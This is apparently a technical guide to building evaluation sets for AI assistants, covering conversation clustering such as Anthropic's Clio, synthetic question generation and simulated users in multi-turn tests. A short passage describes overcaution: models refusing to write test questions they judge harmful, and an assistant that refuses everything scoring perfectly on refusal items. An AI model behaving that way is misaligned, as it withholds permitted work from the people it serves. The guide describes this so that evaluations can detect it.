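The builder can turn a theme into a test set by clicking "Evaluate". According to Microsoft's *Create or modify a test set to evaluate your agent*, such a set contains up to 100 questions that users asked, so it isn't synthetic. The builder still has to supply an expected answer for every grading method except a general quality score. The platform can also generate questions from the agent's documents, but Microsoft warns that these are poor at revealing gaps in the documents. Users' questions can reveal those gaps because users don't know what the documents leave out.

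These themes describe topics. The support company could learn from them that account access is going badly, but not that the assistant keeps sending codes to lost phones. However, the software gives a reason for each sampled answer it rates as poor, and the company could group those reasons into themes that describe failures.

Each theme lists only its latest 100 questions, which may cover a short period for a busy agent. If the support assistant's 10,000 conversations arrived evenly over a month, the billing list would cover half a day and the account list three days. A test made from the billing list could then be mostly complaints about one afternoon's outage.

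### Anthropic's Clio

Anthropic built Clio to learn how people use its Claude models without having staff read the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues describe how a model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and k-means then groups the embeddings of the summaries. Clio uses UMAP only to draw a map for analysts. The researchers tried other grouping methods but found that k-means worked surprisingly well, since conversations vary gradually rather than forming distinct groups.

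Claude names each group using 50 random summaries from inside it and the 50 summaries outside it that are closest to its center. It is told to choose a name that sets the group apart from its neighbors. In Lee's notebook, the model is also told to distinguish similar groups, but it is given only one group at a time. A model given only complaints from locked-out customers might call them "Account problems". If it is also given a neighboring group's complaints about changing an email address, it has a reason to write "Cannot log in after losing a phone".

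Claude then arranges the groups into broader categories. Tamkin and colleagues tried HDBSCAN for this step, but it produced worse results than Claude. Clio also removes groups that contain too few users or conversations, and a last check removes any whose description could identify someone. The researchers estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $49.

Clio was tested on 19,476 synthetic conversations in 20 known categories. It formed its own small groups and then assigned each group to a category, which placed 94% of conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy on real traffic is probably lower, because Claude wrote the test conversations to fit the categories, and every grouping method that worked in Chirkova and colleagues' comparison did far better on synthetic items than on real ones. In a separate check on real conversations, human reviewers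 found that about 3% of the conversations in each group didn't clearly belong there.

Anthropic still uses the system, which has been called Anthropic Insights since August 2026, according to an update to the original announcement, *Clio* (2024). Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which three outside institutions used the system for their own studies in spring 2026.

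Clio's themes have also been used to create synthetic data. The blogger Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that it looks at the topics, not the conversations, and then has people and models produce new data on those topics to make Claude refuse less often. The entry *Clio* in an online guide to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reports that Clio's groups informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of which tasks the model prefers. Working from themes protects users' privacy, but whoever writes the questions sees only a theme's name and summary and has to guess how users phrase their requests.

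### How grouping goes wrong, and how to check it

Rare items disappear because HDBSCAN labels them as noise and Clio removes small groups on purpose. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, gives a group of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of what Clio would remove. Tamkin and colleagues accept that this makes Clio unsuitable for finding rare behavior, even when that behavior is serious.

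The company should therefore record what share of items the software discards and read some of the discarded ones. If HDBSCAN labels 60 of the 240 complaints as noise, someone can read all 60 in an hour or two and start a new theme by hand if several describe the same fault. Some faults are too rare to form a theme even this way. If the assistant mishandles a request that appears in only five of the 10,000 conversations, and a fifth of those customers complain, the company receives one complaint, which can't form a cluster at any minimum cluster size.

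When the company already suspects a rare problem, it can have a model answer a yes-or-no question about every conversation, which Clio also supports. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations and reports that requests violating its election rules made up about 0.002%. That would be about five conversations, far too few to appear as a theme if each theme needs at least 50.

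**One group can absorb items that belong in others.** In a test without preset categories, Clio put many synthetic questions about geopolitics into a category named "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". To catch this, the company can check what share of items fall in the largest group, then draw 20 items from that group at random and ask whether one rubric could cover them all. If it couldn't, as when billing and refund complaints have merged into "payment problems", the company can run the grouping again on that group alone.

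Repeated texts can also produce a large group. Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?", a popular puzzle for chatbots, and more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings. The company can merge these near-copies before grouping, as long as it records how many there were.

**The themes can change with the random seed.** UMAP and k-means both make random choices, which are determined by a number called the seed. Always using the same seed makes a run repeatable but hides this variation. The company should run the procedure with, say, five seeds and compare the results. The ARI gives one figure for each pair of runs. For a single theme, it is more useful to divide the number of items that both versions share by the number that appear in either. If the lost-phone theme has 70 complaints in one run and 65 in the next, and 60 of them are the same, the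 overlap is 60/75, or 80%. A theme whose overlap is repeatedly below 50% is a poor basis for a set of test questions.

Few published figures measure how stable themes are across runs. Jung and colleagues ran their procedure twice at each of six values of k and checked whether each prompt landed in a category where the ranking of chatbots varied most or one where it varied least. The results agreed for 86% of prompts (a kappa of 0.71). This supports their findings about rankings, but it doesn't show that the runs produced the same themes, because a prompt could move between two categories of the same kind without lowering the figure. Jung and colleagues also used k-means, so the figure is of little use to someone using HDBSCAN.

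**The name is based only on the items the model read.** Suppose 15% of the items in a large group describe a different fault from the rest. A random sample of ten items has about a 20% chance of missing that fault, while a sample of 50 almost certainly includes it. Even with a larger sample, the model may produce a name that covers only the majority, or one so broad that it covers everything.

Reviewers of Clio judged 99% of the names for groups of ordinary conversations to be accurate. Names for groups that safety filters had flagged did slightly worse, at 96%, mostly because they were too general. Accuracy is a lenient test, because "Account problems" is accurate for any account complaint. For a stricter test, the company can mix 20 items from the group that the naming model wasn't given with 20 from neighboring groups, and have someone pick out the group's members using only the name and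 description. If they find 18 of the 20 members but also pick 12 of the neighbors, the name is too broad to guide a question writer.

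## Writing test questions from the themes

Of the support company's 90 refund complaints, 60 are about an outdated rule or time limit. Husain and Shankar say it is a common mistake to ask a language model for test questions without giving it enough structure, because the questions come out generic and repetitive. The company would make this mistake if it told the model only that customers have trouble with refunds and asked for a hundred questions. Better methods give the model more information, such as a list of cases, a document, real questions to imitate or a description of a user.

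### What a plain request produces

Generated questions tend to be longer than real ones. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, had GPT-5.2 write questions from articles in the Danish National Encyclopedia. The synthetic questions averaged 10 to 20 words, while real queries from the encyclopedia's users averaged 7. A typical real query was "Human anatomy", while one synthetic question asked for a yes or no answer, with a brief reason, on whether impressionism differed fundamentally from earlier European painting. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) compares 31 generated search queries with 51 real ones and reports that the generated ones were also longer.

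In the Danish case, the synthetic queries made a computationally heavy search method look more useful than it was. The method has a language model draft a hypothetical answer, then looks for documents that resemble it. It found documents for 86.4% of real queries, while a lighter search found them for 72.2%, a gain of 14.2 points. On synthetic queries rewritten as keywords, the gain was 32.9 points. Hussain and Nielbo's main comparison shows a larger gap, in which over 90% of synthetic queries appeared to need a language model's help with the search, against 27.8% of real ones. These two figures seem to have been calculated differently, because the lighter search already found documents for roughly 60% of the synthetic keyword queries.

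In *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana*, Filice, Karnin and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same plain instructions for writing questions from each of 147 papers on coronaviruses and related research. Most of the questions they sampled were long, specific and full of technical terms, and most began with "What are", "How do" or something similar. The 2,019 questions followed only 573 patterns in the grammatical classes of their first five words.

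Repeating the same request can produce many near-duplicate questions. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) asked GPT-5 mini for 200 batches of five exam questions, clearing the conversation after each batch. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50. The rate varied by subject and was only about 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging. The model starts each request with no record of its earlier output, so it keeps generating its most probable ideas.

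### Choosing the cases before the wording

Husain and Shankar recommend deciding what each question will be about before a model puts it into words. The developer chooses a few dimensions, or ways that users' requests differ, and lists some values for each. A combination takes one value from every dimension. Husain and Shankar suggest writing 20 combinations by hand, to learn which ones make sense, and then having a model add more. In a separate request, the model turns each combination into a question.

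The dimensions should come from suspected failures. Suppose the company's refund limit was 14 days until it extended the limit to 30, and the assistant seems to be applying the old one. The company might choose these dimensions:

- Reason: a double charge or an unwanted renewal
- Days since the payment: 10, 20 or 40
- Form: a few keywords or full sentences

There are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. Two of them make little sense, because a monthly plan that renewed 40 days ago has renewed again since, and the customer would be asking about two payments. That leaves ten combinations, four of which might become these questions:

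| Reason | Days | Form | Question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double charge | 20 | Keywords | "charged twice 20 days ago refund" | Still possible, with a link to the form |
| Double charge | 40 | Sentences | "I just noticed you took two payments 40 days ago. Can I get one back?" | Past the 30-day limit, with an offer to pass the case to staff |
| Unwanted renewal | 10 | Keywords | "refund plan renewed 10 days ago" | Still possible, with a link to the form |
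| Unwanted renewal | 20 | Sentences | "My plan renewed on the 3rd and I meant to cancel. It's the 23rd now. Am I too late?" | Not too late, with a link to the form |

If the assistant answers just yes or no, only the 20-day questions can reveal the fault, because both the old and the new limit allow a refund at 10 days and neither allows one at 40. A model given only the word "refunds" has no particular reason to choose 20 days.

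The company can have the model write ten versions of each combination, for a total of 100 questions. It should store the combination with each question so that it can see which cases fail and later change their weights. This reweighting is needed because 40% of the questions concern a payment made 20 days ago, and few real customers may be in that position.

Listing every combination and then removing the invalid ones guarantees that rare cases appear, but it works less well when most combinations are invalid. In that case, Husain and Shankar have the model propose combinations directly, which gives more realistic ones but misses rare cases. They also advise against generating tests for a fault that the developer can fix immediately. If the assistant's instructions still contain the 14-day limit, the company should correct them first and then use the questions to check the correction.

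### Writing questions from documents

Husain and Shankar base their advice on practice and report no experiment. Filice and colleagues provide some evidence for it with DataMorgana, a tool that combines a grid of this kind with documents. The developer describes types of question and user in a settings file and can set how often each appears. For every question, the tool draws one value per dimension at those frequencies and picks a document at random. A language model then writes three candidate questions with answers. Finally, the tool removes candidates that don't fit the settings, make no sense without the document, or have answers that aren't faithful to it.

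The general-purpose settings vary questions along four dimensions. A question can be factual or open-ended, include or omit a remark about the user's situation, take one of four styles from short keywords to long conversational sentences, and use wording close to or far from the document's. Together these give 32 combinations. DataMorgana's questions on the coronavirus papers included "death rate 1918 influenza young adults" and "Are there new ways to make better vaccines?"

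These questions followed 1,248 grammatical patterns, compared with 573 for the plain request. Filice and colleagues also measured the share of questions that had a four-word sequence in common with another question in the set, which fell from 92% to 37%. The share was 91% when they specified only the types of user and 40% when they specified only the types of question. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from specifying the type of question, although the experiment used only four types of user.

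Maximizing variety of wording can make test questions less like real ones. In a second experiment, Filice and colleagues compared DataMorgana's questions with real users' questions about the same Wikipedia passages. Of the users' questions, 36% shared a four-word sequence with another one, compared with 14% of DataMorgana's. Yet the users' questions were less similar to each other in meaning. The users reused common phrases to ask about a wider range of things.

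The frequencies in the settings file are also only as accurate as the developer's knowledge of the users. The organizers of a 2025 competition for RAG systems had no real traffic to copy when they set theirs. According to *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report*, they used DataMorgana to write an unseen test with seven question dimensions and four types of user: novice, expert, researcher and journalist. This approach suits a competition because every system is tested on the same questions.

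*YourBench* (2025) describes another tool that works from documents. It splits each document into passages and gives a model one passage at a time, along with a summary of the whole document. The model chooses how many questions to write based on the passage, and must quote the words that support each answer. Several models write questions for the same passages, because models differ in the questions they tend to write. Human reviewers judged 96% of o3-mini's questions to be valid, but these questions covered a narrow range. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the most varied questions, though a somewhat smaller share of them were valid.

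YourBench also used Wikipedia pages to imitate seven subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Averaged over subjects, the models ranked in the same order on the imitation as on the original, but for individual subjects the agreement was weak (a rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 is perfect). The comparison also provides little evidence about user questions, because the original was an exam.

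Neither tool can write a question about something the documents leave out, so the company should also take topics from users' conversations.

### Imitating real questions

Developers can also show the model seed examples, as the database company Chroma does to steer its generated queries. In *CASTLE*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Airbnb, which was preparing a search box for ordinary language and had no queries yet. The company described trips to survey participants and asked what they would type, which produced about 500 seed queries.

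The CASTLE method gives a model one seed and two listings from the same search. The guest had booked the first listing or shown more interest in it than in the second. The model has to write a query in the style of the seed that fits the first listing better. The pair also serves as the answer key, because a good search engine should rank the first listing higher. Three annotators checked 200 examples and agreed with the key in 91% to 93% of cases.

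After the launch, Wei and colleagues compared five ways of generating queries with 7,165 real ones. Two were adaptations of InPars and Promptagator, the methods from 2022 for training search models. "Listing pairs only" leaves out the seeds, and CASTLE-R uses real queries as seeds. An attribute is a requirement such as a pool or a location. The last two columns show the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the real queries, which is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit:

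| Source of queries | Mean words | 1–2 words | 9 or more words | Mean attributes | KL, length | KL, attribute types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InPars style | 6.0 | 0% | 1.1% | 3.8 | 9.51 | 0.42 |
| Promptagator | 6.0 | 0% | 2.8% | 3.8 | 9.33 | 0.39 |
| Listing pairs only | 16.4 | 0% | 97.7% | 5.1 | 12.91 | 0.12 |
| CASTLE | 6.2 | 3.9% | 10.8% | 3.2 | 1.01 | 0.08 |
| CASTLE-R | 5.5 | 8.1% | 5.2% | 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
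| Survey answers | 7.2 | 15.6% | 27.6% | 3.0 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Real users | 4.4 | 34.9% | 10.0% | 2.0 | – | – |

Wei and colleagues emphasize that CASTLE's divergence in length is about nine times smaller than the best earlier method's, which makes the improvement sound larger than it is. CASTLE's queries are about as long on average as those of the InPars and Promptagator versions. Those versions score so much worse largely because they produced no queries of one or two words, and KL divergence grows very large when one distribution has almost nothing where the other has a lot. CASTLE produced some of these short queries, but real users wrote nine times as many. Where a user typed "cabin", the generator might write "cozy mountain cabin near ski resort".

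The survey answers were closer to real queries in length than anything the model wrote, so the model lost some of the seeds' brevity. Using real queries as seeds helped only a little. Promptagator also had survey answers as examples, which shows that including seeds in the prompt isn't enough. CASTLE adds listing pairs, instructions in some prompts to keep the seed's structure, and prompts that encourage variety, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

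Wei and colleagues suggest choosing seeds by length so that they include a fair share of very short queries. The support company would therefore take its seeds from its random sample of 200 conversations. Complaints are poor models for wording because people who write them usually explain what went wrong.

### Giving the model a persona

Another common technique is to tell the model who is asking. In October 2026, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, published a test of this on car searches at Autotrader UK. They started from structured searches, such as a make, a maximum price and a distance, and had six language models put them into words. Each model had its own set of searches and expressed every search in the set with nine different prompts. The plain prompt contained only the search and a general instruction. The others added one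 or more of the following:

- Personality: high, low or neutral levels of five traits, translated into cues such as polite or hesitant wording
- Adjectives: words such as "reliable" or "sleek", where they suited the car
- Syntax: an instruction to write, for example, a noun phrase, a string of keywords or a question, with two examples
- Demographics: facts about people in a particular UK postcode area, which the researchers used only on their own

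The researchers compared the 118,098 generated queries with 15,304 that people had typed into the live site. The divergence in the table is based on embeddings, and only the order of the values matters. The last column comes from a separate check of difficult queries:

| Added to the plain prompt | Divergence from real queries | Mean words | Judged unfaithful, among difficult queries |
|---|---|---|---|
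| Personality, adjectives, syntax | 813 | 17.3 | 42% |
| Personality, syntax | 822 | 17.1 | 42% |
| Adjectives, syntax | 831 | 15.7 | 40% |
| Syntax | 842 | 15.7 | 38% |
| Demographics | 894 | 18.9 | 37% |
| Nothing | 902 | 15.3 | 32% |
| Personality | 927 | 20.8 | 28% |
| Personality, adjectives | 929 | 21.5 | 37% |
| Adjectives | 945 | 16.5 | 33% |

The four prompts with syntax instructions came closest to real traffic. Adding personality alone made the queries less like real traffic, mainly by making them longer and more often phrased with "I" or "my". However, small models trained on those queries became better at interpreting queries written by volunteers. A prompt that produces good training data can therefore be a poor choice for a test that should resemble real use.

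Even the closest prompts produced queries that were far from real traffic. Real queries averaged 4.8 words, and 47% of them had one or two words, compared with 0.9% of the generated ones. Adding syntax instructions to the plain prompt didn't shorten the queries. Much of the length came from how much the models had to include, so a developer who wants short questions has to give the model less to include. Of the 23 search fields that the live site could interpret, the generated queries covered an average of 5.1 and the real ones 2.4. The generated Airbnb queries also mentioned more attributes than users do.

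The refunds grid has this fault too, because every combination states when the customer paid. The company should add "not stated" as a fourth value for the days since payment. One resulting question might be just "refund?", and a good answer would give the 30-day limit and ask for the date of payment.

Syntax instructions can also make generated queries less faithful to the original search. Ventirozos and colleagues examined 927 generated queries that every trained model had misinterpreted, and a panel of three language models judged 37% of them unfaithful. The most common fault was a missing requirement, often because the generator had dropped a small word such as "under" or "within". One generator turned a minimum price of £500 into "under £500". Another added a town and a price preference from the demographic description, producing a query for the cheapest Volvo near Doncaster when the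 search specified neither. The 37% figure is probably too high, because one of the researchers checked 100 cases and confirmed only 60% of those the panel had flagged. It also applies only to the difficult queries, not to all 118,098.

In a test set, such errors make the answer key wrong. If the model shortens a refund question and drops "20 days ago", the assistant may be marked wrong for not using a date the customer never gave. Someone should compare each finished question with the combination it was written from.

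### Removing bad questions

Most tools remove near-duplicates by comparing embeddings. YourBench treats two questions as duplicates when their similarity is above 0.9, and Lingo and Chhajer use 0.85. For the refunds theme, either threshold could remove questions the test set needs. "I paid 20 days ago, can I get a refund?" and the same question with "40 days" are worded almost identically but need opposite answers. The company should look for duplicates only among questions written for the same combination.

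A filter can't make the model produce new ideas, and Lingo and Chhajer found that filtering alone wasn't enough. It worked well once each new request also listed recent ideas, overcrowded topics and neglected categories. In the third step of their full method, the model estimates how likely another model would be to produce the same idea and discards anything at 10% or above. This step is sensible for inventing packaging, but in a test of customer support it would remove the obvious questions, which are probably among those that customers ask most.

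YourBench keeps one question from each group of duplicates and gives it a weight equal to the group's size. The weight reflects how often the generating models wrote the question, so a company shouldn't treat it as a measure of how often users ask that question.

Some questions contain their own answers. For example, "Can I still use the 30-day refund limit?" includes the limit the assistant was supposed to look up. A question that copies unusual words from a help page makes that page easier to find, which is why DataMorgana has a setting for wording questions differently from the document. The company should also compare generated questions with the seeds. If a question repeats a complaint that developers have already used to correct the assistant, a correct answer is weak evidence that the assistant will answer new customers correctly.

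A model may also know an answer from its training, so a correct reply doesn't show that the document search worked. The company can detect this by asking the questions with the search turned off. To avoid the problem, the YourBench team collected 7,368 documents published after March 1, 2025, but models trained since then may have seen them. Training can also cause wrong answers. If the company's old help pages were public, the assistant's model may have learned the 14-day limit from them.

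YourBench's software looks for questions without a supported answer by checking that the quoted evidence closely matches the source passage. This catches invented quotations, but a genuine quotation may still not answer the question. Twenty trained annotators therefore reviewed about 2,000 questions, three to each question, and accepted about 85% as clear, sensible and answerable from the source. If the other 15% stayed in the test, an assistant that failed all of them but answered every other question correctly would score only about 85%.

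A person should therefore read every question in a set of a few hundred. Generating only a few questions at first saves work. In interviews for *Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025), practitioners at IBM wanted to review three to five examples before generating more. One of the five practitioners called synthetic data a "copy of a copy", in which each step may amplify bias.

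The reviewer also has to know what real questions look like. AI Evals FAQ's *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025) warns against relying on generated examples when nobody can verify that they are realistic. It gives the same warning for specialized documents such as legal filings, languages with little training data, high-stakes fields such as medicine, and groups of users whom the model may misrepresent.

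### Natural questions and frequent questions

Microsoft uses a language model to judge the questions that Copilot Studio generates. The model checks whether the questions fit the agent's purpose, reflect plausible goals and confusions, are ones a person would naturally ask, and repeat one another. It also assesses how many kinds of intention they cover. For some types of generation, Microsoft adds a check that the questions cover the agent's topics or can be answered from its documents.

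These checks are useful for finding bad questions and gaps. Two of them concern how natural a question seems, and a high rating there doesn't show that users ask such questions often, or at all. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, provides a clear example. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote prompts on six political topics, with real prompts as seeds. Annotators then saw 120 sets of three prompts, one real, one generated and one made by filling in a template, and ranked them by how likely a real person was to have typed them. A lower rank is better:

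| Annotators | Real | Generated | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.53 |
| Three language models | 1.71 | 1.56 | 2.26 |

Annotators found the generated prompts about as realistic as the real ones, although they often disagreed. But the two collections had very different mixes of prompts. Chalkidis had divided the generated prompts evenly, so a third of those on immigration asked for help with writing, compared with only 9 of 150 in the real collection. Chalkidis doesn't treat the real collection as representative of real traffic either, but the example doesn't depend on that. The annotators compared prompts with the same topic, purpose and point of view, so the difference in mix couldn't affect their rankings.

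The same applies to the refunds grid. "My plan renewed on the 3rd and I meant to cancel" sounds like something a customer would write, even if only one customer a year writes it. A judge who reads questions one at a time can't tell how common each one is, so the company has to compare the whole set with its traffic.

Filtering by human likeness could make a test less realistic. The language models in Chalkidis's study preferred generated prompts to real ones overall, mostly because of prompts that asked for an opinion. A judge with similar preferences might reject "Timetable?" and keep a well-formed sentence. The company can check for this first by mixing some real questions into the set. If the judge rates them lower than the generated ones, the company shouldn't use its score to remove questions.

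### Questions the assistant should decline

Filtering out unanswerable questions removes some that real users ask. Some customers will want tax advice, ask about a feature that doesn't exist, or try to find out about someone else's account. A test made only of answerable questions can't show whether the assistant invents replies to questions like these. The company should remove questions that are unanswerable by accident and deliberately add other unanswerable ones, each with a note on why the assistant should decline and what it should offer instead.

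It is hard to be sure that a large collection has no answer to a question, so Filice and colleagues left out unanswerable questions when they reimplemented an earlier generator for their comparison. A company with a hundred help pages can have someone check that the answer is missing. Microsoft finds that questions generated from an agent's topics or instructions, rather than its documents, are good for revealing reasonable requests outside the agent's main tasks.

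The practitioners at IBM also wanted ambiguous cases and partial matches, but doubted that language models could write them reliably. Models sometimes classify a test question as harmful and refuse to write it. Santillán Cooper and colleagues recommend automatic retries and models that fail less often. If only a few questions are needed, such as an attempt to redirect another customer's refund, writing them by hand may be quicker.

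For each question the assistant should refuse, the test set should include a similar one it should answer. For example, the assistant should refuse "How much did you refund my husband last month?" if the account is his alone, but it should answer "Has my refund from last month gone through?" Without the questions it should answer, an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score on this part of the test.

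The company should also report this part separately. The Danish encyclopedia's system declines to answer whenever it finds no documents, and Hussain and Nielbo gave each of these refusals the lowest possible score. That makes sense if the encyclopedia can answer nearly every question. If the support company scored refusals the same way, it would penalize the assistant for correctly declining to discuss the husband's refund.

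## Simulating users in conversations of several turns

Most of the refund questions above put the customer's whole situation into one message, but real customers often spread it over several. One might write "Can I get a refund?", then add that she paid 20 days ago, and mention only in her third message that the company charged her twice. An assistant that answers the complete question correctly can still fail when the details arrive this way, for example by assuming after the first message that she wants to cancel a renewal and not revising that assumption. To test for this, the company needs a person or, more often, a simulated user to reply to the assistant.

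### Failures that build up over a conversation

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and solving math problems, into short pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. The 15 models did 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once, and the drop appeared even in two-turn conversations. The models filled gaps with guesses, proposed complete solutions too early, and then relied on those solutions even when later messages didn't fit them.

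The size of the drop depends partly on how the simulated users behave. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that simulated users are passive and don't correct the model's wrong assumptions, as a customer might by writing "No, I meant the March payment", so the tests overstate the drop. Laban and colleagues expect their simulation to understate it, because their simulated users always end up supplying all the necessary information and real ones may not. Scores also fell with patients' real questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), where GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on first questions and 59.0 on later ones, although follow-up questions may simply be harder.

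Newer models still have the problem. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and found that the drop varied by task and model. They then took 237 conversations that had gone badly, replaced one of the model's earlier replies at a time with "Acknowledged", and had the model continue. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final answer. Some of that is probably luck, since they tried about six replacements per conversation, but a control run on one model showed gains beyond those from running the conversation again. A model's earlier replies can therefore worsen its later answers, an effect that single-question tests can't measure. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, used training to bring small models back to between 92% and 100% of their single-message performance.

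The support assistant also has to search for help pages, which adds another way to fail. A search using only the customer's latest message, "It was 20 days ago", will find very little. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions into pieces and tried them on ten models with seven search methods. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the system searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest. Some systems did worse even when all the pieces were in one message, because the new wording changed what the search found. Others found the right documents over several turns but failed to combine them. The search method that scored best on complete questions had the largest drop in conversation, so the company can learn little about how its search will perform in conversation from a good Hit@5 on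 single questions.

### What a simulated user consists of

Many studies of simulated users rely on τ-bench, a test of customer service agents that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built at the company Sierra. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The table sets one of its customers, Mei Davis, beside one the support company might write:

| Part | Mei Davis | Support customer |
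|---|---|---|
| Goal | Return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions | Get a duplicate payment back |
| Facts to reveal | Her postcode; if she can do only one of the two, she wants whichever saves more | She paid 20 days ago and doesn't have the invoice number |
| Persona | In debt, sad and very brief | Types a few words at a time |
| Stopping rule | Send a stop signal once the goal is met | Stop on receiving the refund form, or after two unhelpful answers |
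| Agent to talk to | A model with access to the shop's orders and written policy | The support assistant, with a test copy of the database or simulated tool responses |

The simulated user sees the conversation but not the agent's database lookups. After the stop signal, a program compares the database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent's messages contained any information the customer needed. In Mei Davis's case, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else, and tell her the amounts she could save, $54.04 and $41.64. Yao and colleagues revised each customer's instructions until only one outcome was possible. This makes grading easy but leaves out customers who would accept several solutions.

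τ-bench also measures consistency. Its pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If it succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 runs has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^2 of only 15/28, or 54%. In the original tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

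The rule for when a simulated user ends the conversation needs care. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's customers stop only when they have what they came for, so they never give up. Adding an instruction to give up may not be enough. Google's ConvApparel project told its simulated shoppers to quit if they became too annoyed, and still found a gap between them and real shoppers.

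### Two comparisons with people

Two studies from 2026 replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people who followed the same kind of instructions. The first, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), began by changing only the model that played the customer. The agent, GPT-4o, completed 67.0% of the shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its completion rates with GPT-4o and Kimi-K2-Thinking as customers were in between.

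They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most groups, and gave each person four of 18 tasks. The tasks came from six difficulty levels, defined by how often GPT-4o had succeeded with a simulated customer in five runs. At each level, the researchers took the difference between the success rates with people and with simulated customers. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of human conversations, is the calibration error. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE):

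| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error, points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

With simulated customers, the average over the six levels was 50%. That happens to be almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English, but it is about 11 points too high for speakers of AAVE. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded in 52.1% of tasks with Standard American English speakers and 33.4% with AAVE speakers, though the older AAVE group had only 22 people. The difference between dialects was statistically significant, but the differences between countries were not.

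The measured calibration errors are probably larger than the true ones. Tasks that failed in all five simulated runs went into the 0% level, but some of them failed only by chance, and people would sometimes succeed at those even if the simulation were perfect. American participants succeeded at tasks in the 0% level 30.8% of the time. This problem affects every group, so it doesn't explain why the match was worse for some than for others.

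Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of them and the customer in 40.0%. With people, the agent was at fault in 24.5% and the customer in 62.2%, often because the customer misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. A company that read only simulated failures would learn little about helping confused customers.

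The second study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), covered more models and more tasks. It compared 31 simulators with 451 Americans, who between them worked through all 165 τ-bench tasks, three people to a task, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The simulators were more cooperative than the people and gave out more information early. Asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and thanked the agent. People used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and were quicker to accuse the agent when something went wrong.

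Zhou and colleagues call testing with simulated users an "easy mode" for the agent. The agent they tested succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in as many as 77.8% with a simulator. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people.

To compare simulators overall, the researchers combined four kinds of behavior, the calibration error and the customers' ratings into an index from 0 to 100. For each measure of behavior, with a value M for the model and H for people, the score is

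100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. On the whole index, the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. Outside the GPT series, models that were stronger overall were not reliably better at playing customers.

Simulated customers also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55% of the scale for how human-like the agent was and by 18% for its overall score, but GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic database check had marked as failures.

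Both teams tried to fix the problem by changing the simulator's instructions. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite, the match improved for AAVE speakers, Indians and Kenyans but worsened for speakers of Standard American English and Nigerians. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite, but it expressed too much doubt and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

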